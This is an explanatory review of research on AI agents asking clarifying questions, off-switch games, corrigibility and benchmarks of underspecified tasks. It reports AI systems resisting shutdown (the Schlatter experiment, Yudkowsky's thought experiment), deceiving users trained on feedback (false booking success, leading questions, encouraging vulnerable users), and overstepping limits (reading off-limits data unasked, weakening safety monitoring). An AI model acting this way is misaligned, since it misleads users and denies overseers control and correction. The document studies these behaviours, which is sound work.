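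*CharacterFlywheel* (2026) reports a related failure in a social chat product. The twelfth version of its model won an unusually high 70.7% of comparisons according to a reward model trained on users' conversations, but real users' depth of engagement fell by 2.9%. In both cases, the model had learned to produce responses that a predictor of approval scored highly. This is evidence that training exploits weak measures of what people want, but it doesn't show a model changing anyone's answer.

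Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, found behaviour much closer to steering. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one task, a user wanted to book a trip, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to give poor ratings when the model reported the error, so it learned to say that the booking had succeeded. At other times it carried on as if it had not tried to book, for example by requesting more information, which looked like a request for clarification but served to avoid reporting the failure.

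The researchers then had another model, GPT-4o-mini, remove problematic conversations from the training data. The model being trained stopped lying about bookings and learned to discourage them with leading questions, such as "are you sure you want to go to New York with this weather?" Nobody had taught it to ask these questions; it learned to because they earned good ratings and the filter didn't remove them.

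In a task that resembled therapy, only 2% of the simulated users would reward the model for encouraging harmful behaviour, and their descriptions suggested that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The model couldn't choose whom to talk to, but it learned to encourage these users while giving the others sound advice. Standard tests for flattery and toxicity showed no difference between the trained model and the original.

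The researchers chose tasks where manipulation would be rewarded, and language models played all the users. The trained models, which also included Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, are small and old by current standards. A more important limitation for clarifying questions is that the training rewarded only good ratings, so the models were not trying to find out which of several goals was correct. The results show that training can produce leading and evasive questions, but not that an agent unsure of its goal would use them to choose an easier goal.

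Some evidence comes from agents trained to clarify requests. In preliminary experiments for *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, the agent learned to keep asking the same vague question, such as whether the user had anything to add. The simulated user was so cooperative that it revealed another part of its hidden goal each time. The researchers switched to a stricter simulated user for training.

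M R and colleagues checked whether their assistants, which asked about pictures, had learned a similar trick. They audited 667 answers from the simulated user to each of two assistants. For the assistant trained with a patient user, 31% of answers revealed two or more missing details. But of the details the user stated, the assistant had asked for 18% specifically and 81% by topic, and the user had volunteered only 1%. This assistant therefore seems to have earned most of its reward by asking relevant questions.

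In both projects, the simulated user had a request that questions couldn't change, so the agents could exploit the user's helpfulness but couldn't persuade the user to want something easier. An agent has more opportunity to influence what a manager wants if the manager is still deciding.

It is less clear how far wording alone can move people. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) taught people how a delivery vehicle earned points and then showed them pairs of routes. Some were asked "Which path do you prefer?" and others "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" The second wording shifted answers slightly towards the route that had collected more points, and the effect was statistically significant even with nine people per group. Asking which path reflected better decision-making had no significant effect. In a version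 of the task that involved chance, a question designed to move people towards one standard significantly moved them towards a different one.

Displaying a figure for each route, such as its points, had a clearer effect than changing the question. The agent on the drive might therefore influence the manager's answer more by choosing which figure to show, gigabytes saved or hours lost, than by rewording its request. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried only a few wordings, chosen by hand, but an agent trained on managers' replies could try thousands and keep the ones that worked.

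## Does uncertainty about the goal keep an agent deferring?

An agent that steers its manager towards an easier goal does less harm if the manager can still stop it. But an agent with a fixed goal has a reason to avoid being switched off, since it couldn't then reach the goal. As Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". He proposes building machines that aim only to satisfy human preferences and start out unsure what those preferences are. Such a machine would have a reason to ask before acting, and if someone reached for its off switch, it would take this as evidence that it was doing something wrong.

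Researchers formalise this idea as an assistance game. A human and an AI receive the same payoff, which depends on the human's preferences, but the AI doesn't know those preferences. It has to learn about them while it acts, and the human can act in ways that teach it. Alexander (2022), in *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference*, gives the example of a babysitting robot that takes the children to the park on Saturdays. One Saturday the park is on fire, and their mother blocks the door and screams at the robot not to go. A robot with a fixed goal of visiting the park would ignore her, but one playing an assistance game would infer that she probably didn't want the children to go.

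### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) reduces the problem to a single decision. A robot can take an action immediately, bypassing the human. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can defer by announcing the action and waiting for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off.

Suppose the action is worth 10 if the human wants it and −4 if not. The −4 might be the loss from moving a live project's file, which the agent on the drive could later move back. If the robot thinks the two cases equally likely, acting is worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 4 = 3. A human who never errs would allow the action when it is worth 10 and otherwise block it, which is worth 0, so deferring is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5.

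Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that deferring to such a human is never worse than acting or switching off. Its advantage over the better of those two is

min(P(*U* > 0) × E[*U* | *U* > 0], P(*U* < 0) × E[−*U* | *U* < 0])

where *U* is the action's value to the human. The first amount is the good the robot would give up by switching itself off, and the second is the harm it would risk by acting. In the example they are 5 and 2, so deferring is better by 2. The advantage is positive whenever the robot thinks the action might be good and might be bad, even if it is almost sure which. The human's decision is valuable for the same reason as the answer to a clarifying question. If the robot thought of the human as something like lightning, which might switch it off at random, it would gain nothing by waiting.

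Real people make mistakes, so suppose the human blocks a good action, or allows a bad one, with probability *e*. Deferring is then worth 0.5 × 10 × (1 − *e*) − 0.5 × 4 × *e* = 5 − 7*e*, which is more than 3 only if *e* is below about 0.29. This threshold falls as the robot becomes more confident.

| Robot's probability that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of deferring | Deferring is better if *e* is below |
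|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3 | 5 − 7*e* | 0.29 |
| 62.5% (the agent on the drive) | 4.75 | 6.25 − 7.75*e* | 0.19 |
| 95% | 9.3 | 9.5 − 9.7*e* | 0.02 |
| 99% | 9.86 | 9.9 − 9.94*e* | 0.004 |

Sometimes the robot is right not to defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool with no one else on board. The car knows it should drive there safely, and the toddler can't judge its driving, so it would be irresponsible to show the toddler an off switch. *The Off-Switch Game* also covers people who err less often when more is at stake, and *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to any beliefs and any pattern of mistakes.

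Designers could make a robot defer more by leaving it less sure of people's wishes than the evidence justifies, but this would also make it less useful. In simulations, the robot lost more usefulness when it had more actions to choose from.

The size of the possible harm matters too. Suppose a robot is 99% sure that an action is worth 10, but gives a 1% probability to a loss of 1,000. Acting is worth −0.1, so switching off, which is worth 0, is better than acting. Deferring is worth 9.9 − 19.9*e*, which is better still if the human errs less than about half the time. A robot that thought the worst possible loss was 4 would defer only to a human who erred less than 0.4% of the time.

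### When the agent trusts itself more

Russell saw the off-switch result as a step towards provably beneficial AI. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, examines what happens without some of the assumptions behind the proof. In an example adapted from Russell, an AI assistant called Rob can book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking is equally likely to be worth anything from −10 to 90 to her, so booking without asking is worth 40 on average. If Alice's answer always reflects what she wants, she will say yes 90% of the time, and those bookings will be worth 45 on average, so asking is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5. But if her answer is misleading more than about 1.2% of the time, Rob does better to book without asking. Her answer might mislead him because he mishears her, or because she is lying or deceiving herself about what she wants.

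Rob still values information in this example, because hearing Alice's answer would never leave it worse off if it could then do as it liked. But at an error rate of 2%, it would book the hotel whatever she said. Deferring means accepting her decision, so an agent can want to know what people think without deferring to them.

Neth also drops two assumptions about how the agent reasons. The first is that it maximises expected utility. Designers might prefer an agent that gives extra weight to the worst case, or one that uses ranges of probabilities when it lacks evidence for exact ones, but such agents can have reason to avoid information. The second is that the agent is certain it will always update its beliefs by Bayes' rule. Exact updating can require an impractical amount of computation, and an agent that knows its reasoning might go wrong can sometimes do better by refusing even free information.

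Neth accepts that an agent with a reasonable prior shouldn't always defer to people who make mistakes. But Russell's approach is attractive because designers can't write down people's preferences correctly, and they may find a good prior just as hard to write down. An agent with a bad prior might be confident that people would accept a permanently orange sky if that stopped climate change, and go ahead without asking.

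Neth's argument shows that uncertainty about the goal doesn't guarantee deference, but not how often real agents would refuse to defer. In the off-switch game, even a small probability of a very large loss gives an agent a strong reason to defer, which suggests that the most dangerous agents would be those that wrongly rule out great harm.

An agent may also know things that the human doesn't. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, give the example of an assistant that helps someone delete files. The person knows whether their computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. The assistant knows whether the code it has for the job is legacy code, written for 1.0, or modern code, written for 2.0. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

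| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always defers but can't say which code it has, the person should allow the deletion only on version 2.0, for an average payoff of 1. They do better, averaging 1.75, if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and defers only when it has modern code, because legacy code does little harm on the wrong system. But if the assistant could report which code it had, it could always defer, and the person could make the right choice every time, averaging 2.

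However, Garber and colleagues proved that two partial remedies can make the best policy less deferential: giving the human more information, and letting the human and the agent exchange limited messages.

### When there is nothing left to learn

In the off-switch game, the robot can learn about the human's preferences only from whether the human switches it off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged that a robot with other sources of information might disable the switch, learn from those sources and then decide for itself. Eliezer Yudkowsky has made a more general version of this objection, which he calls the problem of fully updated deference.

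Suppose a powerful AI thinks three goals are equally likely to be the right one. If it pursues the right goal, it will achieve 100 units of value, and if it pursues a wrong one, it will achieve none. It expects people to achieve 50 without it, whichever goal is right. Someone reaches for the off switch. If the AI had to choose a goal at once, it would expect to achieve only about 33, so it should accept being shut down. But it could resist, watch people until it knows which goal is right, and then pursue that one. If the delay reduces the result by 5, the AI expects to achieve 95 by resisting.

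An AI that can foresee learning which goal is right has a reason to protect itself even before it learns it. Uncertainty that it can never resolve doesn't keep it deferring either. Once no further evidence would change its probabilities, it averages over the remaining goals and acts on the result, as if it had always had one fixed goal. It would then have the usual reasons to resist anyone who tried to change that goal or its way of learning goals. If its way of learning was wrong, it would settle on a wrong goal, and people could no longer correct it.

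Alexander illustrates this with an AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour. The humans tell it to shut down, because they know their favourite colour and would probably use plenty of it themselves. The AI asks which colour it is, and they say red. It then kills them all and makes red paperclips. The AI was uncertain about what people wanted, but only about the colour.

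The AI defers because it thinks people's actions are a good guide to the right goal, and it can learn from any good guide. So if designers made it believe that watching people would teach it nothing more, they would also remove its reason to defer.

### Is the starting point the real problem?

Ivan Vendrov, defending Russell's approach, replied that this argument mixes up separate problems. In Yudkowsky's example, the AI gives the true human goal a probability of zero from the start, which no supporter of the approach would recommend. If the true goal is instead one of the three, and the AI's estimates are accurate, resisting shutdown achieves 95 by people's own standards while shutting down achieves 50, so the people reaching for the switch are making a mistake. The AI might overestimate what it can achieve, but Vendrov pointed out that a capable AI with false beliefs is a danger under almost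 any approach. He was more concerned that competition may lead developers to select AI systems more for effective action than for accurate beliefs. He concluded only that fully updated deference was a weak argument against the approach, not that the approach was promising.

Paul Christiano commented that many researchers were unwilling to set the first problem aside in this way. They expected designers to choose a wrong prior, or thought the available data could never determine what people value. They were interested in corrigibility because it might protect people in these cases. For them, fully updated deference is a good argument that uncertainty about goals can't provide this protection. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem about inferring goals from behaviour supports their concern.

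Christiano saw room for optimism if an AI is still far from having learned everything. He understood Russell to hope that cognitive science would keep up with AI, so that people always had a good enough model of human values. Christiano thought this was mostly plausible for a brief period. But he was less excited about protecting people from an AI's ignorance of their wishes, because people obviously don't want an AI to murder everyone.

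Alexander also published a short exchange between Russell and Yudkowsky. Russell objected that an AI could become certain of a terrible goal only if its prior had ruled out everything better. He argued that if the AI learned a goal that gave people 99.9% of what they could have had, they would probably still do far better than by their own efforts. He added that "keep observing" is an action too, so the AI would let people decide whether to allow it unless observing was guaranteed to be harmless.

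Yudkowsky answered that an AI stops exploring when it no longer expects useful evidence, even if it is still uncertain. He thought that by the time it stopped, any learning rule anyone knew how to state would have led it to a goal that would destroy everything people value. He agreed that learning preferences was progress over writing them down, but said that even a perfect learning rule wouldn't produce an AI that people could shut down. Alexander concluded that the main disagreement seemed to be about whether the AI's model of what people want could end up wrong and impossible to correct.

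Russell and Yudkowsky also seem to want different things from deference. Russell wants it to prevent mistakes while the AI is learning, and he thinks people need it less as the AI comes to understand them. Yudkowsky wants an off switch that works even if the AI has learned the wrong thing. He seems right that an AI's uncertainty about which of its candidate goals is correct can't provide this, because the correct goal may not be among them. How much people would need such a switch depends on the AI's starting assumptions. Language models have strengthened Russell's side since their 2022 exchange, because an AI that has read so much about people is unlikely to start by considering only goals like making paperclips.

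In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) also defends the idea behind assistance games. An urgent request to shut down is evidence that continuing might be catastrophic, so an agent that cared about human preferences would have a strong reason to comply. Yudkowsky's AI would already have taken this evidence into account and might still decide that the humans were mistaken, just as Rob might decide that Alice was. But Thorstad argues that anyone who expects this must explain why an advanced AI would be so confused about human preferences, or care so little about them, that it would ignore an emphatic warning.

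Some apparent resistance to shutdown comes from unclear instructions. In an experiment that Thorstad discusses, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that requesting the next problem would run a script to shut them down. OpenAI's o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 avoided shutdown 88% to 95% of the time. The models had instructions to complete the task, but none that gave shutdown priority. When researchers at Google DeepMind told three leading models how to comply, or explained the reason for the shutdown, the resistance disappeared.

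Engineers also need a way to build this kind of uncertainty into a trained system. Alexander found no natural place for it in the usual training of neural networks, though Russell replied that future AI might combine neural networks with more programmable methods. *The Oversight Game* (2025) instead has an agent learn from rewards when to act alone and when to ask. The off-switch game is a special case of this setup, but the agent defers because it has learned that deferring brings more reward, whether or not it is uncertain about human preferences.

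### Making correction the aim

Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, proposes making correction the agent's goal. His corrigible agent thinks of itself as "a flawed tool" and focuses on giving its principal the power to fix its flaws. It might learn exactly what its principal wants and still have just as much reason to accept correction.

Potham and Harms recommend making corrigibility an agent's single overriding objective. In *CAST*, short for "corrigibility as singular target", Harms argues that developers probably shouldn't train for corrigibility as just one property among many. An agent that also wanted to cure cancer, for example, would have a reason to avoid being shut down before it had done so.

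Harms explains the idea through stories about Cora, a corrigible agent, and her principal, Prince. When Prince tells her to draw pictures of cats, she obeys because his orders are one of the ways he can correct her. She could make more drawings by building a factory, but that would go beyond what he asked and would be hard to reverse. After several hours, she realizes that Prince may have wanted only a few pictures and assumed she would stop, so she checks whether to continue, even though nobody has told her that anything is wrong.

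In another story, Prince asks Cora to "make the house look nice". She guesses what he means, but she doesn't trust her own taste and can think of several other meanings, so she asks. She learns that he wants her to tidy and clean. He has complained before that she bothers him with trivial things, so she stops asking when more questions would probably annoy him. She then starts with changes that are easy to undo, such as putting rubbish in a bin instead of burning it, and quietly describes what she is doing.

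Even so, she throws away a crumpled piece of paper that turns out to be Prince's notes. When he confronts her, she admits throwing it away and offers to explain why, in case this helps him correct her. Her questions don't prevent the misunderstanding, but he gets his notes back because she hasn't burned them.

An agent that calculated the value of an answer might ask many of the same questions, but Cora is also cautious about influencing Prince. He gets drunk on Friday nights, which makes him less able to correct her. She could secretly give him a drug that removed his desire for alcohol, and she expects he would later be glad of it. Instead, she offers him the drug openly and accepts his refusal.

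Potham and Harms give a similar example, in which a corrigible model is told to maximise a company's profits. The model asks about the timeframe, which methods are acceptable and whether it should point out possible harm to others. It also makes sure that its principal can change or stop the task at any time.

### Objections and missing tests

An agent that cares only about its principal's control has no other values to stop it from helping a bad principal. Potham and Harms describe a principal who orders a pamphlet denying the Holocaust. By their definition, an agent that refuses and offers accurate history instead is not corrigible. Harms lists empowering dictatorships among the risks of corrigibility. In *Announcing the Corrigibility Research Fund* (2026), he suggests that the principal could be a team of trustworthy people who might have to agree before the AI could proceed. He doesn't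 consider this a complete solution. A team that has to agree may be unable to give an instruction when its members want different things.

Empowering someone is also hard to define precisely. Harms proposed a mathematical definition but later withdrew it. The formula took a hypothetical set of values and compared how well things would go, by those values, if the principal acted on them or on their real values. An agent could increase the difference by making things go badly whenever the principal acted on their real values, which is what principals normally do. Harms concluded that such an agent would have a reason to ruin the universe. Removing the part of the formula that caused this would leave other problems, such as giving the agent a reason to accumulate power while the principal's wishes were unclear.

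Harms had hoped that developers wouldn't need to get corrigibility exactly right, because a nearly corrigible agent would help them find and fix its remaining flaws. In *AI corrigibility debate*, the researcher Jeremy Gillen agrees that corrigibility is a very good target but doubts that developers could reach it by patching flaws as they find them. Harms now shares some of these doubts. He compares the problem to repairing an engine that makes a grinding noise. An engineer may get rid of the noise without fixing the fault, but can discover the mistake by running the engine. Developers of a very powerful AI might not survive a similar test, so they would need a much better theory of how minds work to know which warning signs to look for.

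Researchers have hardly tested the proposal. In 2025, Potham and Harms set out plans to train language models for corrigibility alone, check whether corrigibility lasted as models grew from 7 billion to over 70 billion parameters, and test whether the models would accept new instructions that conflicted with earlier ones. In an October 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin, Harms said that essentially no empirical work had followed, with no benchmarks, training runs or papers testing the idea.

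Some evidence supports a related method. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) describes how to modify a goal so that an agent pursuing it accepts updates. The method worked in simple environments where standard methods failed. Language models on a coding task also showed much less incorrigible behaviour when their prompts gave them the modified goal. But these models were following a description of corrigibility, whereas Harms wants to train a model to have corrigibility as its only aim.

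Harms now manages a fund for corrigibility research, with at least $200,000 in grants planned for 2026. According to *Corrigibility Research Fund grantees round 1*, the first round drew over 100 applications for about $2.5 million in total, and eight applicants shared $132,000. In *How I'm evaluating corrigibility grant applications*, Harms still calls the field "very nascent". Many applicants wanted to test whether current language models behave incorrigibly, which he considered easy and not very interesting. Others took corrigibility to mean shutting down on request, or having no choice but to obey. Harms means a broader disposition that includes pointing out one's own flaws and preferring straightforward plans.

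## What do current AI agents do when an instruction leaves something out?

Cora, the corrigible agent in Harms's stories, asks Prince what he means when she is unsure, and stops asking when more questions would annoy him. AI companies want much the same from their products, and some publish rules about it.

### What developers ask for

Under OpenAI's Model Spec of October 2026, as Mowshowitz summarises it, a model should follow both the letter and the spirit of its instructions. When a question is ambiguous, the model should cover the possible meanings if it can. It should check with users if it expects they wouldn't endorse their request on reflection, or if it finds an opportunity they might want to take. It should also ask for clarification when needed, or offer a safer alternative.

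Covering every meaning works well for a written answer, because the reader can pick the part that applies. It rarely works for actions. The agent on the project drive, for example, can't both move a live project's file and leave it where it is. In the 2025 version of the Model Spec, OpenAI gave its models more useful advice for such cases, which was to work out which actions were sensitive to assumptions about the user's goals and to ask clarifying questions as appropriate. The agent could then move large files from finished projects without choosing between A (free space) and B (archive finished projects), because both goals call for it. It would need to ask only about the live project's file.

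In Anthropic's constitution, Askell and Carlsmith warn against needless questions and also discuss long tasks that Claude carries out on its own, where waiting for a person can waste a lot of time. They say Claude should look for ways to avoid the delay, such as asking a question and continuing with other work, or making a choice that people can see and reverse. A pause is most likely to be worth the time just before a potentially destructive action.

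Both companies also rank the principals. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the outer boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work subject to both. Anthropic puts itself first, then operators, then users, although Askell and Carlsmith don't treat this as a strict hierarchy. A ranking settles conflicts between instructions, but if none of the principals has mentioned live projects, the agent still has to guess or ask.

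Under another, more helpful rule in the Model Spec, models should control the side effects of their actions and tell people about them. Slowing down a live project is a side effect of freeing space, so the agent has a reason to mention it even if nobody has told it to protect live projects. In October, OpenAI began letting users override this rule, which previously only OpenAI could change. Mowshowitz regretted the move, though it may make little practical difference.

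These documents describe what the companies are aiming for. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI's caveat that the models in its products "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". Researchers test what agents actually do by giving them tasks with something missing.

### Long tasks with details removed

*LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) took tasks on which AI agents could already make good progress and removed one or two details from each instruction. The tasks came from three existing benchmarks: MCP-Atlas, which tests the use of software tools; TheAgentCompany, which simulates office work at a software company; and SWE-Bench Pro, which consists of real faults in code.

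The researchers had agents attempt each shortened task several times to see whether the missing detail mattered. They discarded instructions that had become a different task, such as "find all users" instead of "find all users between 18 and 34", and kept 285 shortened tasks. Agents always failed 121, had mixed results on 94, and reliably filled the gap in the other 70.

Five models then attempted the tasks with and without a tool for asking the user questions. A language model simulated the user. It was given the full instruction but answered only questions about the removed details, and otherwise told the agent to use its best judgment. The table counts a task as solved if at least one of a model's three attempts succeeded.

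| Model | Asked, software tools | Asked, office work | Asked, code repair | Tool tasks solved when it couldn't ask | Tool tasks solved when it could |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 97% | 87% | 81% | 42% | 74% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73% | 48% | not tested | 47% | 78% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 79% | 11% | 39% | 71% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 63% | 18% | 12% | 46% | 72% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50% | 32% | 0% | 44% | 65% |

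With the full instructions, the same models solved between 87% and 100% of the tool tasks. So in most cases, being able to ask recovered more than half of the performance they had lost, but not all of it.

How often a model asked depended heavily on the kind of task. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 79% of its attempts at office tasks but only 11% of its attempts at code repair. It still solved 79% of the code repairs without asking, more than any other model, perhaps because an agent can often find a missing detail by reading the code. GPT-5.2 solved 69% when it couldn't ask and 91% when it could. A low rate of asking therefore doesn't show whether an agent found the answer elsewhere or failed to notice that anything was missing.

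Pu and colleagues also had a language model look for faults in the questions. It criticised the quality of GPT-5.2's questions in 97% of the attempts in which GPT-5.2 asked any. The most common fault across the models was combining several questions in one message, though a busy manager might prefer one message with three questions to three interruptions. It also judged that GPT-5.2 asked for more clarification than it needed in 38% of these attempts. Gemini 3 Flash more often asked for too little, which it did in 31% of its own.

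How a detail was left out also mattered. In a separate test with Gemini 3 Flash, the researchers sometimes replaced a detail with a vague phrase, such as "the file", instead of deleting it. Vague phrases could be particularly difficult because they often led agents to make confident but wrong assumptions, while a deletion could make the gap easier to notice. "Old project drive" is one such phrase. It sounds complete, so nothing in it prompts the agent to ask what "old" describes.

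### Unclear goals and unclear limits

An instruction can leave out what the agent should produce or what it must not do along the way. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared these two kinds of omission using 48 adapted computer tasks, such as setting the permissions on a shared folder or writing a report from access logs. Each task had one complete version and six versions in which the goal, the context (such as which data source to use) or the constraints were either ambiguous or missing.

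The study tested five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4 Pro, in each of four harnesses, the software that connects a model to its tools and manages the information it receives. Every combination was run three times, for a total of 20,160 runs. Nobody replied to the agents' questions, so a run counted as unfinished if the agent stopped to wait for an answer.

| What was unclear | Asked | Finished the task | Kept to the constraints | Did both |
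|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | not compared | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| Goal, ambiguous | 13.2% | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% |
| Goal, missing | 31.8% | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Context, ambiguous | 11.7% | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% |
| Context, missing | 15.6% | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| Constraints, ambiguous | 5.8% | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% |
| Constraints, missing | 4.9% | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

Agents asked about missing goals more than six times as often as about missing constraints, likely because an agent that doesn't know the goal gets stuck. In one run of the folder task, the agent inspected the existing settings and then wrote, "Please specify the desired permission configuration and required final action." An agent that hasn't been told about a constraint can finish the job without ever learning that there was one.

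The project drive has the same structure if the manager wants space, but not at the expense of live projects. The agent can carry out "free space" from start to finish, but nobody has mentioned the constraint about live projects. These results suggest that an agent would seldom ask about it.

The score of zero for missing constraints partly reflects how the researchers built the tasks. Nobody had told the agents the rules, the tasks included tools for reaching protected information, and every finished run broke the rules, regardless of model or harness. The low rate of questions is better evidence about the agents. When the constraints were ambiguous, agents had at least some sign of a limit, but they still asked a question in only 5.8% of runs.

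To estimate how much a reply would have helped, Huang, Li and colleagues took each run in which an agent had asked and substituted the average result of the same model and harness on the complete version of the task. In symbols, the estimated success of a run is

(1 − *C*) × *J* + *C* × *F*

where *C* is 1 if the agent asked and 0 if not, *J* is 1 if the run succeeded and 0 if not, and *F* is the average success with complete instructions. The estimate for missing goals rises from 12.5% to 36.6%, but for missing constraints it rises only from zero to 3.2%. This is because agents rarely asked, and not because the answers would have been useless. Among the runs in which agents did ask about something when constraints were missing, the estimate is that 65% would have succeeded. The method is generous, since it assumes that any question, however narrow, brings a reply with everything the instruction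 left out.

An overseer who looks only at the finished work may not notice a broken constraint. In the access-log task, DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote 12 reports, half with complete instructions and half with ambiguous constraints. The reports were identical character for character, but in five of the runs the agent had read off-limits material without asking any questions.

In October 2026, ABC News reported on two cases in which, according to OpenAI, its agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken safety monitoring.

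The harness also affected how often agents asked. Across the six incomplete versions, agents in a harness called NullClaw asked in 26.6% of runs, compared with 8.5% to 10.7% in the other three. A company that tests a model in one harness and sells it in another could therefore misjudge how often it will ask. The two GPT-5.6 models did best with complete instructions but came fourth and fifth of five with incomplete ones. However, the test counted stopping for an answer as a failure, so an agent that sensibly waits can score worse than one that makes a lucky guess.

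### Asking, assuming or not noticing

Instead of asking, an agent can state an assumption and proceed, so the person can at least see the guess. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (Wen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) measured how often deep-research agents do this. These agents search the web and academic papers and write long reports with citations.

Wen and colleagues first studied how people leave information out of their questions. Three junior researchers used one of these agents for two weeks and rewrote their questions when an answer disappointed them. In 176 cases, the final question contained information that the first one lacked. The first question left out the scope, such as a place or period, in 45% of these cases, a precise technical term in 37%, and a preference about the answer in 33%. Wen and colleagues then removed the same kinds of information from questions in three research benchmarks.

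They sorted the agents' responses into three groups. An agent could ask the user for clarification, state an assumption and answer, or answer without any sign of having noticed the gap. A language model did most of the sorting, and it agreed closely with the researchers on a sample of 192 responses. These are the results for the vaguest version of each question, with the range across the three benchmarks:

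| Agent | Asked | Stated an assumption | Showed no sign of noticing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 with search tools | 13–18% | 8–33% | 55–74% |
| DR Tulu-8B | 0–1% | 13–51% | 48–87% |
| Tongyi-DR | 1–2% | 6–18% | 80–93% |

The last two are small models trained specifically for this kind of research. DR Tulu's public website accepts only one question at a time and doesn't let users continue the conversation, so a clarifying question from its agent would be of little use. GPT-5.4 comes from a line of general models that people use in conversation, which may be why it asked more often.

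Scores for how well the reports met the original need fell by 26% to 65% on the vaguest questions, but the citations supported the agents' claims about as well as before. One question was about using the drug tranexamic acid for bleeding after a tonsil operation. When the researchers removed the mention of the operation, the report shifted towards bleeding in the lungs, and its score halved. Such a report could easily mislead a reader, because checking the sources would reveal nothing wrong.

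In three of the four kinds of omission, reports that stated an assumption lost more quality than reports that showed no sign of noticing the gap. Wen and colleagues suggest that agents may notice only the worst gaps, which are also the hardest to fill by guessing. If so, the comparison doesn't show that stating assumptions is harmful. Even so, agents often guessed wrong when they knew they were guessing, which is when a question would have been easiest to justify.

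A stated assumption can still help afterwards, if the person reads it. A researcher who sees "I have assumed you mean bleeding in the lungs" can correct it and run the search again, though this takes some time. If the agent leaves a similar note at the end of a day's work on the drive, it may come too late for a team that has already lost a morning.

### When an answer comes too late

An agent that does ask may ask too late for the answer to help much. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) measured how much an answer helps at different points in a task. They took 84 of the shortened tasks from *LHAW* and supplied the missing detail whether or not the agent would have asked. They inserted it as a message from the user after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the number of actions each model usually took with the full instruction. A typical message began, "By the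 way, I should have mentioned".

Their reasoning was that each action based on a guess leaves less for the answer to change. They expressed this as a limit on the value of the answer at time *t*:

*V*(*t*) ≤ *V*(0) × (1 − *C*(*t*))

Here *V*(0) is the value of having the answer at the start, and *C*(*t*) measures how committed the agent already is, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). For twenty large files from live projects, the answer to one general question was worth 30 when each wrong move did moderate harm. If the agent has already moved five files, *C* is 0.25 and the answer is worth at most 22.5.

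The researchers expected commitment to grow fastest when the goal is missing, because the goal affects every later step. They expected it to grow more slowly when the agent lacks an input, such as a file's location. The table shows the share of tasks that agents solved in at least one of three attempts.

| Tasks and missing detail | Known from the start | Told at 10% | At 30% | At 50% | At 90% | Never told |
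|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software tools, goal | 80% | 78% | 50% | 44% | 39% | 40% |
| Software tools, input | 57% | 46% | 36% | 36% | 25% | 33% |
| Code repair, goal | 83% | 86% | 81% | 67% | 71% | 46% |
| Code repair, input | 83% | 100% | 92% | 79% | 75% | 63% |
| Code repair, constraint | 81% | 81% | 74% | 74% | 68% | 56% |
| Office work, goal | 20% | 11% | 8% | 10% | 12% | 12% |

In the tool tasks, information about the goal lost most of its value between 10% and 30% of the way through. Information about inputs lost value more slowly and still helped a little at the halfway point. Gulati and colleagues conclude that agents should confirm the goal within their first few actions and ask about inputs in the first half of the task.

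They also conclude that an answer after the halfway point is worse than none, but their figures only partly support this. In the tool tasks, agents did worse with a very late answer about an input than with no answer. In code repair, however, an answer at 90% still beat no answer by 12 to 25 points for all three kinds of detail in the table. The steep fall for goals appears only in the tool tasks, which took 6 to 20 actions, so "10%" there means the first or second action. Some figures come from only about 20 combinations of model and task, and a few rise as the answer gets later, probably by chance.

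For the drive, the agent should probably work out what "clear out" means before it moves any files. It can wait to ask where the cheap storage is until it needs to know.

Gulati and colleagues also recorded when agents asked questions without being prompted, in 300 sessions of office work. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions, and its first question came 43% of the way through on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked exactly one question in 23% of its sessions, on average halfway through. Gemini 3 Flash never asked. It isn't clear that the agents that did ask lost anything by waiting, because in office tasks being told the goal 10% of the way through helped no more than being told at 90%. In the tool tasks, questions this late would have come much too late to settle a goal.

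These rates are also much lower than the 87%, 79% and 32% that Pu and colleagues found for the same three models on office tasks from the same benchmark. The two studies used different selections of tasks, so how often a model asks on one set of tasks is a poor guide to what it would do on another.

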